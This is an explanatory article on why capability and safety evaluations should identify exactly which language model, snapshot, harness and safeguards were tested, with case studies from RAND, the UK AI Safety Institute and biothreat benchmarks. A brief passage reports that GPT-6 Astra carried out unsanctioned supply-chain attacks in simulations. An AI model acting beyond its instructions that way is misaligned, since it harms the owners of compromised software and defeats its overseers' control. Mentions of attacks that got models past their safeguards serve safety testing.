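# Reporting which language model was tested: model identity in capability evaluations

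## What does it mean to say which model was tested?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or what people can do with its help. AI companies run these tests before they release a system, government institutes and academics run others, and clinical, legal and policy writers cite the results. Each result holds for one system in one set-up. Model identity is the information that lets a reader identify that system. A name is often not enough, because several models can share a name and one model can have two names.

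A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment (a "token") at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. The weights then stay the same until the developer changes them, so strictly speaking, the weights are the model.

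ChatGPT and Claude.ai are products built around such models. A product adds standing instructions that the user does not normally see (the system prompt), may add web search or a memory of past conversations, filters messages, and determines which model answers. All of this affects results, and the developer can change it without changing the weights. For example, safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt improved one Claude model's handling of harmful requests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.

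Many capability evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical or biological misuse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) calls these a key component of AI companies' safety policies. In an uplift study, often a randomised controlled trial, researchers give one group of people access to a model, leave another group with ordinary tools such as internet search, and measure how much better the first group does. The model is the treatment, like the drug in a clinical trial, so a reader who does not know which model was tested learns only that some model helped or did not.

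### The layers of identity

Identifying a model starts with its developer and family, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 1.5. Most papers report these, but finer details are often missing. A common scale makes it easier to see how much those details matter.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is such a scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, computes it from benchmark scores, covering 59 benchmarks and 264 models by the count in its *Included benchmarks*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describe the method, which comes from educational testing, where item response theory puts students who sat different exams on one scale. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is σ(α × (C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number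 into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave C − D, and so the expected scores, unchanged. The size of the unit is arbitrary too, because changing the slopes can offset any stretching of the scale. Epoch AI fixes both by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It warns that a score of 140 means nothing by itself, but a gap of 10 points is half the distance between those two models. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 25% to 72%. Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model as data arrive, which can shift old values slightly, so it is safest to compare scores from the same edition.

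Tier is a model's place in a family sold in several sizes. In an older edition of the index, Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150.0, GPT-5 mini at 142.0 and GPT-5 nano at 139.2, all at medium reasoning effort. Someone who reads the nano result as a GPT-5 result underestimates GPT-5 by 10.8 points, more than half the distance between Epoch's two anchor models. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the three models scored 25%, 19% and 7%.

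A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its own identifier, which often includes a date. The May 2024 snapshot of Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 7% of the problems on OTIS Mock AIME, a test in the style of an American school competition, and the September snapshot solved 23%. Later snapshots are not always better. GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot scored 125.7 and its June snapshot scored 122.2, although noise may explain some of the difference. Developers also save checkpoints, which are states of the weights during development, and may never release them. Anthropic's system card mentions a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards. Anthropic also gives outside testers different iterations of a model before launch, so they may have evaluated weights that readers will never be able to use.

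The route of access is the app, the developer interface (API) or a third-party host. Epoch AI's account of why benchmarking is hard lists the choice of API provider among the decisions that can change a score, and an Epoch diagram reprinted by the news site The Decoder marks model providers as "high impact". For example, a host may store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Default settings also differ by route, so two people who leave everything at its default may test different settings. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 runs at High effort by default in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and at Medium on Claude.ai.

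The test date matters even when the model's name stays the same. After Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it revised the model's biology safeguards, and by September they were triggered 85% less often by harmless medical and elementary biology requests. The same medical questions could get different answers in June and September for that reason alone. Some names are also aliases, which a provider can point to a new snapshot without changing the name.

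Results also depend on the model's settings. The one that usually matters most is the reasoning mode, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. On OTIS Mock AIME, Epoch reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% without reasoning and 58% with up to 64,000 tokens for it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures are 36% and 78%. Each pair comes from a single snapshot of the model, and Epoch lists the settings in separate rows. More reasoning effort can also lower scores. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Fable 5.1 does best at medium effort, because at higher effort it makes small changes in files outside the task, which the grader counts as failures. Temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, also varies between popular benchmark libraries. One uses 0.0, another 0.5 and another 1.0. The Decoder reports that one model's results ranged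 from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

The harness is the software around the model during a test, which supplies prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The computer running the test can also affect the result. Engineers at Anthropic noticed that a strict memory limit can shut down a test environment when memory use spikes briefly, failing a run that would otherwise have succeeded. They then ran one benchmark under six resource configurations to measure the effect. Harness, prompts and settings together make up the elicitation, meaning everything an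 evaluator does to draw out a model's best performance.

Safeguards, the last layer, are the refusal training, filters and monitors meant to stop a system from giving harmful help. They can lower a score by blocking a task. They can also pass the task to another model, which makes the reported model name partly wrong.

### One model with two names

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", and their system card confirms that the two have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted organisations and people, with looser safeguards for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

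Their scores still differ. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but it cannot reflect a difference in underlying ability because the weights are identical. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its production safeguards on. When the safeguards intervened, Claude Opus 4.8 took over cybersecurity tasks and Claude Opus 5 took over biology tasks, except on OSWorld 2.0, where the interrupted task scored zero. Fable's 55.8% may therefore include work by two other models. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced an earlier pair that also shared one underlying model, with Opus 4.8 answering some of the queries sent to Fable 5. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, but an evaluator who asks only about biology could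 see a far higher share.

"Mythos 5.1" also refers to more than one configuration. In the system card's evaluations it means the model with no safeguards, but vetted customers receive a version that keeps some. A test of influence campaigns also uses a helpful-only variant. Anthropic states in each section which configuration it evaluated, although its summary table puts both names at the head of one column and adds the second Terminal-Bench score in brackets.

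### Reproducing, replicating and comparing

How much of this information a reader needs depends on how they want to use the result. Researchers in different fields disagree about what to call the first two uses, but the two are different activities.

Reproducing a result means running the same test on the same system and checking whether the score matches, which requires knowing every layer of the system. Anthropic's run of Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 scored 52.3%, and the public leaderboard lists 51.8%. For Fable 5, the figures are 42.0% and 44.5%. Both parties used Claude Code as the harness, and Anthropic considers the differences within the noise. Without the names of the model and harness, nobody could tell whether the 2.5-point difference for Fable 5 came from noise or from testing a different system.

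Replicating a result tests whether it holds with new questions, new participants or a different model. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, describe re-running old evaluations with a frontier model as "a form of replication". Replicators don't need to run the old model, but they need to know which model it was. Suppose a 2023 study found that a model failed at a diagnostic task, and a new study finds that a model succeeds. The cause might be two years of progress, a move from a small tier to a large one, or a reasoning mode that the first team left off. Gringras and Salahshoor track these separately, as temporal lag, tier lag and configuration underspecification. They argue that a capability claim that doesn't report how the capability was elicited is a claim about one testing configuration.

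When two results are compared, the test conditions have to match or the reader has to know how they differ. In September 2026 many outlets compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. They all named both models correctly, but the two figures came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large advance. OpenAI had given some warning in July, when its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed a threefold rise in Sol's score to retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

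### Five degrees of precision

In a hypothetical study from September 2023, a researcher gives a model 200 pharmacology exam questions, and it answers 70% correctly. The methods section could identify the model in any of the following ways.

1. "We put the questions to a leading AI chatbot." A reader learns that some system could score 70% at about that time. Reproduction is impossible and comparison is guesswork. Another team could try the same questions on a model of its own choosing, but if it got 50% it would have no way to explain the difference.

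2. "We put the questions to ChatGPT." The developer and the product are now clear. In September 2023 free users of ChatGPT got GPT-3.5 and paying subscribers could choose GPT-4, so the reader has a shortlist of two quite different models. If the paper omits the date of the test, the list is longer.

3. "We put the questions to GPT-4." This is enough for a rough comparison with other GPT-4 results. It still fits both the March and the June snapshot, and leaves open whether the researcher typed into the app, with its system prompt, or used the API.

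4. "We put the questions to gpt-4-0613." The reader can look up how this snapshot did elsewhere, and can run it for as long as OpenAI offers it. There is no reason yet to expect exactly 70%, because the prompt, the temperature and the number of attempts are unknown. GPT-4 at least had no reasoning mode to switch on. For a newer model the same degree of precision leaves much more open: Claude Sonnet 4.5's 36% and 78% belong to one dated identifier.

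5. "We sent the questions to gpt-4-0613 through OpenAI's API from 11 to 13 September 2023, at temperature 0, with no system prompt, no tools and no filters of our own, one question per conversation and three attempts at each. The appendix contains the prompt, the script and every answer." A reader can now try to reproduce the result, or change one element and see what happens, and can judge which other results are fair comparisons. If OpenAI withdraws the snapshot, the saved answers remain, and anyone can grade them again.

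The full record for a 2026 model would also need the reasoning effort, the harness and the safeguards in force. The system card's entry for Terminal-Bench 4.0 comes close. It gives the configuration of the model, Claude Code and the mode it ran in, maximum thinking effort, 10 or 15 trials per task and the standard error. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard asks for the exact model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation. They caution that outsiders may still be unable to replicate every result in a thorough report, because the model version, the surrounding software or the test itself may be private.

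## Which safety evaluations left their models unnamed, and what did readers lose?

Since 2023, several widely read safety evaluations have not named the models they tested. The evaluators knew which models they had tested but published only a code or a general description, sometimes without explaining why. The best-known case comes from RAND, an American non-profit that researches public policy and national security.

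### RAND's two unnamed models

In January 2024 RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, with the final results of a red-team study. Researchers played the part of attackers to test whether a language model helps a group plan a biological attack better than the internet alone. RAND had released a preliminary report on 16 October 2023. Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* says that report found that models could produce concerning text but left the practical effect of that text to later work.

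The final study had 12 teams of three people, divided among four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a large language model (LLM) called "LLM A", and one had the internet and "LLM B". The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member. Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios. Two of them had operational experience but little background in biology or language models, and the members of the third knew language models very well.

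Eight experts scored the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). They then met for two days, discussed the reasons behind the lowest and highest scores for each plan, and scored again. A plan's viability is the geometric mean of its two scores, √(biological × operational), so a lopsided plan rates lower than a balanced plan with the same total. For example, scores of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3.0, while 5 and 1 give 2.2.

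The 12 main teams averaged as follows.

| Access | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both LLM groups together | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if access to a model made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and these are all far above that. No plan scored in the "satisfactory" part of the scale. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the capabilities of the LLMs available in summer 2023.

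The report contains quite a lot of detail about the models, but it never identifies them by name, developer, tier or snapshot. The teams used a custom chat interface and received guidance that covered how to set the system prompt. Conversation excerpts carry exact dates, such as 16 August and 22 September 2023, next to the words "LLM (anonymized)". The acknowledgments include thanks to AI laboratories and industry partners for secure access.

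The authors explain in an endnote that they were studying the threat from LLMs in general. They did not attribute results or quotations to particular models because single examples might give readers a false idea of any one model's "inherent risk or quality". That is a reasonable worry about quotations, because one alarming answer can damage a product's reputation for years. It's a weaker reason for withholding the names altogether, since the authors found that the two models behaved differently. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users fell back on internet searches. LLM B answered more readily, but its answers came in small pieces and users had to check them. The authors concluded that the risks of different LLMs "may not be uniform" and that the two sets of safeguards seemed to differ significantly.

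The refusals make the result for LLM A hard to interpret. A team that gets no help may have been using a model that lacked the knowledge or one that withheld it. Removing the safeguards might make the second kind of model more useful, but not the first. If the model had been named, readers could have looked up its results on ordinary biology questions and got some idea of which explanation was more likely.

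What the null result shows about frontier models also depends on which models were tested. If LLM A or LLM B was the strongest model of summer 2023, the result is some evidence about weaker models too, but if both were mid-range, it is no evidence about the strongest one. OpenAI alone offered both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the time, and readers can't tell whether the study used either. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), the newsletter that announced the results, nonetheless described them as a finding about "existing LLMs".

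### Five colours at the UK's AI Safety Institute

In May 2024 the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, published its first technical results. It had tested five language models that the public was already using, which it described as "released by major labs" and called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. AISI's *Fourth progress report* dates the tests to April 2024.

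The five models answered more than 600 private, open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, written by experts. People with PhDs or relevant work experience answered questions from the same set, with web search and up to an hour for each. AISI graded the answers with another language model, which it had adjusted to agree more closely with human graders. Most of the models did about as well as the human experts.

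The cybersecurity test used "capture the flag" problems, in which the solver must get past an obstacle to find hidden text. There were 83 public problems for high-school students, 12 public ones for university students, and 10 that AISI had commissioned privately so that the solutions could not be in any model's training data. Each model had three attempts at a problem. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school set but struggled with the university set. AISI also gave some of the models software tasks to do on their own. Short tasks would take a human expert less than an hour, and long ones could take more than four hours, up to 20. No model completed a long task.

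AISI measured how often models complied with harmful requests, with and without simple attacks to get around their safeguards. With the attacks, every model it tested complied at least once in five attempts for almost every question.

Because each colour always refers to the same model, a reader can put together a partial profile of each one.

| Model | Chemistry and biology | Short software tasks completed | Harmful requests, no attack |
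|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Similar to experts | 20–40% | Tested |
| Blue | Similar to experts | 20–40% | Tested |
| Red | Similar to experts | No result given | Tested |
| Green | Marginally weaker than experts | Under 10% | Complied with up to 28% of private questions |
| Yellow | More often incomplete than experts | No result given | No result given |

Green was weaker than Purple and Blue on the software tasks, and it answered up to 28% of AISI's private harmful questions when AISI asked them directly. A small tier, an old snapshot or a model with little safety training could each produce that pattern, and each would require a different response. Members of the public were using Green at the time, and companies and public bodies quite possibly were too. None of them could tell from AISI's post that the figure applied to a product they were using.

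AISI gave each developer detailed findings about its own model so that the developer could improve the model's safety. Outsiders can't check whether the developer of the model labelled Green changed anything, because they don't know whose later models to test. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders didn't know the models' names or whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

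AISI gave no reason for using colours instead of names. It may have done so because it depended on developers, but this is a guess. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported a criticism by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that under the voluntary testing framework AISI could get access to models only if companies agreed. Dependence on developers explains the May 2024 tests rather badly, because the models were already public and AISI's attacks used only standard API queries.

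AISI has since begun naming models, at least in some of its work. On 28 September 2026 it published a report headlined "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people's systems rely on, and "unsanctioned" means that the model's instructions did not call for it. AISI found that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to TNW, a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off completed such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because readers know the model, its stage of release and the state of one safeguard, they can look for the same behaviour in the released version and ask OpenAI about it. They could have done neither if AISI had called the models "Purple" and "Blue".

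### A name withheld as a hazard

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) did not name the model they tested in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. They built the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), a set of 1,010 prompts about bacterial threats, and tried it out on "a sample frontier AI model", which they call "the pilot model" in the rest of the paper.

The researchers disclose that the model is open-source and say its benchmark results were comparable to those of leading proprietary models. They say they chose it partly to limit costs and partly because real attackers would have reliable access to such a model. They withhold its name because it refused so few prompts that publicising its performance "could constitute an information hazard", meaning information that could help someone do harm. They add that their aim was to show how the benchmark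 can be used on any model.

Fifteen experts rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, hazard to the public and the likelihood that a user would accept them. Ackerman and colleagues combined these ratings into a single risk score and set two thresholds for concern, a lower one for cautious readers and a higher one for readers who tolerate more risk. About 10% of the answers crossed the lower threshold on the combined score, and 1.6% crossed the higher one. The overall grades were B+ and A−, where A means the least risk.

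The model refused only 8.1% of the prompts. The team had phrased them to reduce refusals because it wanted as many answers as possible for the experts to rate, so the figure does not describe how the model treats ordinary users. The authors still find it worrying, since they would expect a safe model to refuse most of the benchmark even with this phrasing.

The paper gives the model a fairly reassuring grade but withholds its name because it considers publishing it too dangerous. The two are compatible because the grade depends mostly on what the answers contained, while the secrecy depends on how seldom the model refused. But readers have very little information for weighing one against the other. Anyone can download an open-source model, and the developer can't take it back afterward, so people who build products on open models have good reason to want to know whether theirs is the one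 that answered more than nine in ten of these prompts.

Ackerman and colleagues argue that if their approach works on the pilot model, it should work on other frontier models, because the pilot model performs about as well as those models. Readers also have to take this comparison on trust, because the paper doesn't give the scores behind it and they can't look up scores for an unnamed model.

The results also contain an inconsistency. One measure counts an answer as concerning if it is either hazardous or both accurate and complete. At the lower threshold, 47.6% of all answers met that condition, but the breakdown by topic gives figures between 75.9% and 94.4% for all nine topics. An overall percentage can't be lower than all of its parts. The breakdown seems to count accurate answers whether or not they are complete. The discrepancy matters because the 47.6% earned a C, one of three grades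 behind the overall B+, while the breakdown gives every topic an F. The experts' individual ratings would resolve it. Without them, another team would need both the benchmark and the model's identity to run the test again.

As a demonstration of a method, the pilot loses less from anonymity than the RAND study does. Readers can still see that 15 experts were able to rate 942 answers and that the ratings produced usable grades. Anonymity does more damage to the finding that the model "currently poses a relatively low level of biosecurity risk", because readers can't tell which model it describes.

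### Product names in the press

In April 2026 the *New York Times* reported on transcripts in which chatbots had given scientists information about biological weapons. In *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Dance names OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as the chatbots in conversations shared by Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Readers can learn much more from this than from what RAND or AISI disclosed, because they know which companies to ask, but these product names do not identify the models.

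Another scientist in the story, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, had tested a product before its release. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which carries the story, calls the firm that hired him only "an artificial intelligence company". SFist, a San Francisco news site, adds that the company strengthened its safeguards after his test, though Relman thought the changes insufficient. He may therefore have tested a configuration that the public never used. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes the conversations as coming from "publicly available AI models", which doesn't fit Relman's case.

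SFist reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The companies also said they were strengthening their safeguards. To test that reply, an outsider would need to know which model produced each transcript, on what date and with which safeguards. If a model refuses the same prompt today, the developer may have fixed the problem, or the prompt may have gone to a different model.

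### Evaluations that name the model

OpenAI published its own study in January 2024, the same month as RAND's final report. Walsh (2024) compared the two in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. RAND's participants had worked in teams, while OpenAI's worked alone. OpenAI's participants tried to find the key information for one defined scenario, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

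Critics attacked the statistics. OpenAI had applied a correction that raised the bar for calling a result significant, and by Walsh's account the results would have been significant without it. Walsh also objected to the scoring, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that were right. These are serious objections, and naming GPT-4 doesn't answer them. But because the model was named, readers know the dispute was about GPT-4, which has published results on many other tests.

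Even so, the name "GPT-4" did not fully identify the model tested. Walsh notes that outside funding does not by itself give researchers access to unreleased or modified models "like the version used in the OpenAI experiment". The public GPT-4 and the tested one may have differed in how readily they answered, which is the difference that matters most for misuse.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) names both models used in a small experiment, although the participants saw aliases. Novices had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous biological task, using only the model assigned to them. Some had a pre-launch checkpoint of Beam, and others had Kimi K3, an existing model. Hiding the names from participants makes sense, because someone who believes they have the stronger model may try harder with it or trust it more.

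Experts graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria. Beam users scored lower, but the sample was small and one participant was a significant outlier, so the developers did not claim that Beam was less helpful. They concluded only that neither model gives novices material help. A reader who doubts that can at least look up how Kimi K3 performs elsewhere. Beam was identified only as "a pre-launch checkpoint", so readers can't tell how closely the tested weights match the released ones.

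### What could a policymaker infer in 2024, and what today?

Walsh noted that RAND's researchers had not been clear about which models they used, and argued that future evaluators should be. If evaluators named their models, he wrote, readers could see whether different models lead to similar answers or the same model leads to different ones, and policymakers could learn whether models with certain characteristics pose particular risks.

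A policymaker who read the two studies of January 2024 saw two null or nearly null results, and would naturally have found two more convincing than one. How much more convincing depends on which models RAND tested, and she could not tell. If LLM A was GPT-4, the two studies partly examined the same model with different methods, which strengthens the conclusion about GPT-4 but adds less about other models. If neither of RAND's models was GPT-4, then three models had produced no clear benefit, and the case for a general conclusion was stronger.

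A reader might also have wanted to know about open models, whose users can remove the guardrails. Mouton and colleagues say they did not test models without guardrails. Given LLM A's refusals, the reader would have been unwise to assume that such a model would be equally unhelpful.

The small size of RAND's study was a larger problem than the anonymity of its models. With one team per condition in each scenario, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more. Plans written without a model scored 3.52 on average, and if a model had raised that by half a point, the study would probably have missed it. Differences between teams were much bigger. In one scenario, three teams used LLM B. The inexperienced team scored 1.25, the regular team 3.24 and the team of language-model specialists 5.24, the highest score in the study. (Fewer experts scored this last plan, without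 the group discussion that lowered other scores by more than half a point on average.) The researchers credited the specialists' result to careful reading of the scientific literature, not to the model.

Printing "GPT-4" in place of "LLM B" would not have narrowed any of those gaps. Readers who only wanted to know whether the experiment detected any benefit from the models it tested lost almost nothing by not knowing the models' names. Policymakers lost much more, because they wanted to know what the result implied about the models on sale in 2024 and those about to be released. The paper left this open, stating that the study had not measured how far beyond the frontier the task lay and that later models might or might not reach it.

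The names matter less for judging models from 2026, because the date of the test alone rules out applying RAND's null result to them directly. LLM A and LLM B were available in summer 2023. Even if one of them was GPT-4, the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 scored 24 points below GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and stronger models have been released since.

The names would still help readers measure change. If a team repeated RAND's exercise with a current model and the plans scored two points higher, it would need to know how much more capable the new model was than the old ones to estimate how general capability affects help with planning. Without the names, the old models could be GPT-4 or something much weaker, and the estimate would change accordingly. AISI identified its models only by colour, which leaves the same gap in the record for April 2024.

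RAND's publications reach different conclusions about whether AI models increase biological weapons risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that current models do, and that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. They use a different method, which includes a historical case study, so their disagreement with the 2024 report could come from better models, the change in method, or both. A first step in separating these explanations would be to give LLM A and LLM B the tests that newer models take, but only RAND and the companies that supplied the two models know their identities.

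## Why can a test not be repeated when the model is not identified?

Suppose the hypothetical pharmacology study described earlier identifies the model that scored 70% only as "a leading AI chatbot". A year later, a second team asks a model the same 200 questions, and it scores 58%. The difference could be chance, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. The second team may also have run the test differently, or tested a different model.

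If chance explains the gap, both teams should run the test more often and average the results. If the procedures differed, the teams have learned that the score depends on some detail of the procedure, such as the wording of the prompt. If the models differed, both scores may be correct, and the second result does not contradict the first. The second team has to rule out some of these explanations, and each detail missing from the first report makes that harder.

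| Missing from the first report | What the second team can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Number of runs and their spread | The 70% came from a lucky run |
| Prompt, settings and harness | The first team drew out more of the same model's ability |
| Tier or snapshot | The first team tested a stronger model |
| Test date | The provider has since changed the model, its safeguards or its system prompt |
| Route of access | The first team's app or host added instructions, tools or filters |
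| The answers themselves | The two teams graded similar answers differently |

The second team can fill some of these gaps itself by running its test ten times to see how much the score varies and by trying several prompts. The identity of the model is much harder to recover. The team could test the models on sale at the time until one scored 70%, but several probably would if the team were free to choose the prompt and settings, so a match would be weak evidence that it had found the right model.

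*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly choose which participants get access to AI. It lists these problems among the threats to a trial's credibility. The threat it calls "incomplete methods description" covers reports that omit the model's name and version, the prompts or the settings. Another, "AI system opacity", covers proprietary models whose version, temperature, system prompt or internal fine-tuning readers don't know.

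Two other threats on the list can prevent a test from being repeated even when the team reported everything it knew. In "model version drift", the developer silently updates the model during the trial, so people in the same group receive different treatments. In "system evolution", the endpoint (the address where the researchers' software sends its requests) later leads to an updated model, and the original is no longer accessible. The guidelines are new and acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

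### How much can chance explain?

Some of the variation in a model's answers is deliberate. At each step the model gives every possible next token *i* a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by 1 and no other token is a serious candidate, the software picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, that share approaches 100%.

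Even at a temperature of 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, because the scores it uses to choose each word fluctuate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons. A provider processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the rest of the batch slightly affects the numbers computed for each request. Successive requests may also go to different processors, which round their calculations differently. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, and the probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average.

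These fluctuations do not affect which token is chosen when one is much more likely than the others, but they can when two are almost equally likely. If the choice changes, every later token follows from different text. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers has many chances to diverge in this way.

Random variation between runs of the same version can't explain a fall from 70% to 58%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats. If the higher rate applied to the pharmacology test, a rerun would change about 14 of the 200 answers. Even if all 14 went from right to wrong, the score would fall by only 7 points. Some changes would go the other way, so the usual shift would be about 2 points.

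If the second team had written 200 new questions, chance could produce a larger difference, because one set may happen to be harder than the other. A difference of up to about 9 points would then be unremarkable, but 12 points would still be suspicious.

Researchers can also use repeated runs to separate chance from change over time. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots score the same items twice a day over several weeks. The difference between two runs on the same day measures chance. For every model, scores from consecutive days differed by more than scores from the same day, and for the presidential actions the excess was 0.08 to 0.20 points. The paper suggests that the provider may have updated the model or routed requests differently, or that the chatbot may have found new information on the web.

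The study also gives a rough comparison between drift and the effect of testing a different model. For Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus, scores for the actions 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. On any single day, these models' scores differed from those of the other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Drift over 25 days therefore changed the scores less than testing a different model would have, at least for these models and questions.

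### A procedure that only looks the same

Differences in test procedure can reverse a conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) on mathematical reasoning, in which the ranking of models changed with the random seed, prompt format, sampling settings and hardware. They also cite METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, which found that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on some multi-step tasks. A second team therefore needs the first team's prompts and harness before it can attribute a lower score to the model.

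Copying the first team's script may still not be enough to repeat the test, because the provider controls part of the procedure. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change that affects users when the provider hasn't disclosed which version changed and when. The change can be a new system prompt, a new filter, or less computing power for each answer.

Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, attributed two of them to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. A researcher testing Grok on X at the time could have recorded the model's name correctly and still been unable to explain the results.

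Abraham and Bucknall point out that setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the random seed reduces variation within a snapshot but does not guarantee that the provider still serves the same snapshot.

### How an alias moves

A name such as deepseek-chat is an alias. When a researcher's script sends questions to it, the provider's server passes them to whichever model is currently assigned to that name. If the provider assigns a different model, the same script tests the new model without raising an error, and the name in the researcher's paper is still correct.

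DeepSeek has continuously offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months, or about one every two months. Two teams that used it half a year apart probably tested different models. Google says its auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable Gemini model. Groq, which hosts other developers' models, automatically forwards requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

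It can be hard to tell from an identifier whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, but elsewhere in the same paper they report that Anthropic's identifiers have referred to fixed snapshots since the Claude 4.6 generation, even though they no longer contain a date. Specialists can describe the same identifier both ways, so a doctor writing up a chatbot test can hardly be expected to describe it correctly without clearer documentation.

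A test date helps only if readers can find out which snapshot the alias pointed to on that date. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offer versioned identifiers, but only two publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to. Eight publish release notes, but these cover new models and prices more reliably than changes to existing models.

Chat apps provide even less information. Seven of the nine developers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. Researchers who tested a model through an app may therefore have been unable to name the snapshot. The most they can report may be the date, the model name on the screen and the subscription plan.

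### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

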